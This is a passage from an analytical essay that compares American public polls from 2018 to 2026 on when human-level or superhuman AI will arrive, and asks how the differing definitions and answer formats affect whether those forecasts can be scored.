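Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. *High-level machine intelligence*, published in 2019, reports their results on timelines. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This standard is easier to meet than ESPAI's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

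Asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, respondents gave median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. For 2028, a quarter of respondents answered 30% or below and a quarter answered 70% or above. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using ESPAI's method, they got a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers in the first ESPAI.

The 54% may partly reflect people who had no idea and said "fifty-fifty". But respondents to a pilot survey in July 2017 also gave a short timeline, with a median 44% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

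Zhang and Dafoe doubted that definitions could explain the gap between the public's forecasts and the researchers', because the gap was so large and because, they said, the pilot had used the researchers' definition. However, the pilot defined human-level AI as matching "an average human being", which is much easier than outperforming every worker at every task, as the researchers' definition required. The size of the gap is also weak evidence, because changes in wording alone moved the researchers' own dates so far.

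### The Future of Life Institute poll

The 2025 figures come from a poll of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns on the subject and describes the findings as "a clear mandate" for policymakers. It also believed the poll was the first large public survey of American attitudes to AGI and superintelligence, but AIMS came earlier.

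A public affairs firm carried out the poll online, using text messages and a panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the definitions that respondents read:

- Expert-level AI can pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The examples included doing original research from start to finish, treating patients as well as specialist doctors and carrying out business plans over several years.
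- Superhuman AI significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The examples included designing better AI systems and solving mathematical problems that people have struggled with for centuries.

Respondents could say the technology was already here, pick one of five waiting times (the shortest was one to two years and the longest over 20), or answer "never" or "not sure". Very few chose "never". On a related question about how expert-level AI would be developed, 10% were not sure and 15% expected something to prevent it.

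Calculating the medians the way AIMS did would mean excluding the "never" answers, and also the "not sure" answers, because AIMS had no such option. Together, these almost certainly made up more than 2% of the total, so the 49% would become a majority of the remaining answers (0.49/0.98 = 0.5). The medians would then be two years or less for expert-level AI and five years or less for superhuman AI, assuming that the 49% includes people who said it already existed.

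The descriptions may have encouraged respondents to give early dates. Bryson Gillette told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. The second statement seems not to have persuaded most respondents, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

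### Polls from 2026

Pollsters have more recently asked different questions. In September 2026 Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These opinions about whether to build it are little evidence of when people expect it.

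In March and April, a more useful poll by YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adults (the same number as AIMS, again by coincidence) how AI compared with professionals at 22 activities, and how it would compare "a decade from now". Each person answered for 15 of the activities, chosen at random.

| Activity | AI is at least equal now | AI will be at least equal in a decade | AI will still be worse in a decade |
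|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% | 20% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% | 23% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% | 34% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% | 33% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% | 41% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% | 44% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% | 52% |

The remaining respondents were not sure. At least half of all respondents expected AI to equal professionals within a decade at only five of the 22 activities. For 12 activities, more people expected AI to be worse than professionals than expected it to be at least equal. These results are very hard to reconcile with the earlier polls. In autumn 2025, about half of Americans expected AI to match skilled experts within two years at tasks that included managing a company's strategy. Six months later, only a third expected it to match professionals at running a business within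 ten years.

People also disagree about what AI can already do. In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* found that 33% of respondents thought AI was better than humans at answering questions that require complex reasoning, and 28% thought it was worse.

An undated US poll by the research company Public First also suggests a longer wait. It found that 55% expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

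### A forecast that slipped, or a way of saying "soon"?

If Americans had kept to their 2023 dates, AGI would have been due by autumn 2025, with superintelligence less than three years away. The 2025 answers instead imply about 2027 for AGI and 2030 for superintelligence. Taken at face value, both dates moved later by about as much time as had passed since 2023.

The match is less striking than it looks because respondents in 2025 chose from ranges that ended at 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. "Within two years" and "within five years" were therefore among the few results the poll could produce. The evidence for a match is that the share was close to half at both points. The milestones also differed. Expert-level AI, as described in 2025, is probably more demanding than what most people imagined when they read "artificial general intelligence" in 2023, so someone who had not changed their mind could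 have given a later date for it.

The 2018 survey's combined date of 2026 and its 54% chance by 2028 are close to the 2023 median of 2028 for human-level AI. The date therefore stayed roughly the same between 2018 and 2023 while the wait got shorter, as it should with a real forecast. Between 2023 and 2025, the date moved later and the wait stayed the same. Neither change is good evidence of a trend, because the question was different each time.

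A forecast can be coherent even if the expected wait never gets shorter. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 29% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it takes more than two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so their median is two years away. If AGI has not arrived a year later and they still think the annual chance is 29%, their median is still two years away. A constant median wait of five years implies an annual chance of about 13%.

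Probably few respondents reasoned like this. The task-by-task answers suggest that many people have no settled timeline, and that they say "soon" when asked about an impressive-sounding AI but are much more cautious when asked about surgeons and judges. The two-year and five-year answers are therefore better read as "soon" than as specific dates, although different people took each poll and some surely did have a date in mind.

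A pollster could distinguish between the two readings fairly easily by repeating the 2023 wording with a new sample from the same panels. If people meant 2025, many more should now answer "already", and the median for superintelligence should be about two years. If the medians were still two and five years, the obvious explanation would be that people meant "soon". Asking half of the sample for a calendar year instead of a number of years would also show how much the answers depend on the format.

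Until someone does this, the polls can show only that a large share of Americans in 2018, 2023 and 2025 said AI at or above human level was not far off, not whether the expected date has moved.

### Did AGI arrive by 2025?

The answer depends on the definition, and AIMS did not give one. The table below applies three.

| Definition of AGI | By the end of 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks | Yes, and arguably by mid-2023 | Yes |
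| Expert-level AI, as in the 2025 poll | No | In some fields, such as mathematics |
| HLMI, as in the 2018 survey | No | No |

In 2023, ChatGPT could already write essays, explain legal terms and correct computer code. By the loosest definition of AGI, the best answer was that it already existed, so the median answer of two years was too late.

Expert-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. METR's time horizon measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the horizon at 80% reliability did not reach three hours until April 2026. At the end of 2025, AI still could not reliably complete three-hour software tasks, so it was not ready to carry out a business plan lasting several years.

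AI has progressed very quickly since then. According to Todd, it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward) in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. But the definition covers a wide range of expert work, including medicine, law and management, and nobody has yet shown an AI running a company for years without help.

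The 2018 definition is even harder to meet because it includes physical work, such as nursing and plumbing, and so covers nearly everything people are paid to do. The 2018 forecast of a 50% chance by 2026 was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time.

People who follow AI closely disagree just as much. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI was already here, which would make the AIMS median too late. The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in April 2025, which would make the median almost exactly right. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, which would make the median roughly ten years too early. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AGI as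 a milestone at all, in an essay linked from their 2025 piece *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

A few forecasts for 2025 were specific enough to check. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. The website is anonymous and so a weak source, but its verdict seems right. Anyone in the AIMS sample who understood AGI that way and expected it by then was also wrong.

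The 2028 forecasts for human-level AI and superintelligence are still open, and scoring them will involve the same difficulty. Solving a Millennium Prize problem comes close to one of the 2025 poll's examples of *superhuman* AI, yet AI has not done everything on the list for *expert-level* AI. Anyone who plans to score the 2028 forecasts should choose the definitions now, before knowing which ones would make the public's forecasts correct.

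### Why the public can be too early and too slow

In the same review, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, and that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

This looks like the opposite of the AIMS result, in which the public gave earlier dates than the experts. But Todd scored different questions, many of them from the LEAP panel, with measurable answers:

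| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
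| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two, so the typical forecast was even further off.

When someone expects AGI depends on how fast they think AI will improve and how far they think it has to go. Suppose one person thinks AI is 10 points short of AGI on some scale and gains 5 points a year, while another thinks it is 60 points short and gains 10 a year. The first expects AGI in two years and the second in six, although the second expects progress to be twice as fast. Many AIMS respondents may, like the first person, have expected slow progress but thought AI was already close to AGI. The YouGov results fit this explanation, because many people thought AI already equalled professionals at some activities, and the totals barely changed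 when they were asked about ten years from now.

Todd's conclusion also depends partly on which questions he chose. Benchmarks and revenue have grown extremely quickly, but he agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. Lists of bolder predictions give a different impression. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* marks several as false, including one that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Such lists collect striking claims, which are more likely to fail than the typical forecast, so they do not really contradict Todd.

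The researchers also seem to have expected some advances too late. Todd reports that the median estimate in the 2024 round of ESPAI was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054, but it seems to have solved one in less than two years. The AIMS respondents gave much earlier dates than the researchers, but they were not asked about mathematics, so their answers don't show that they foresaw this.
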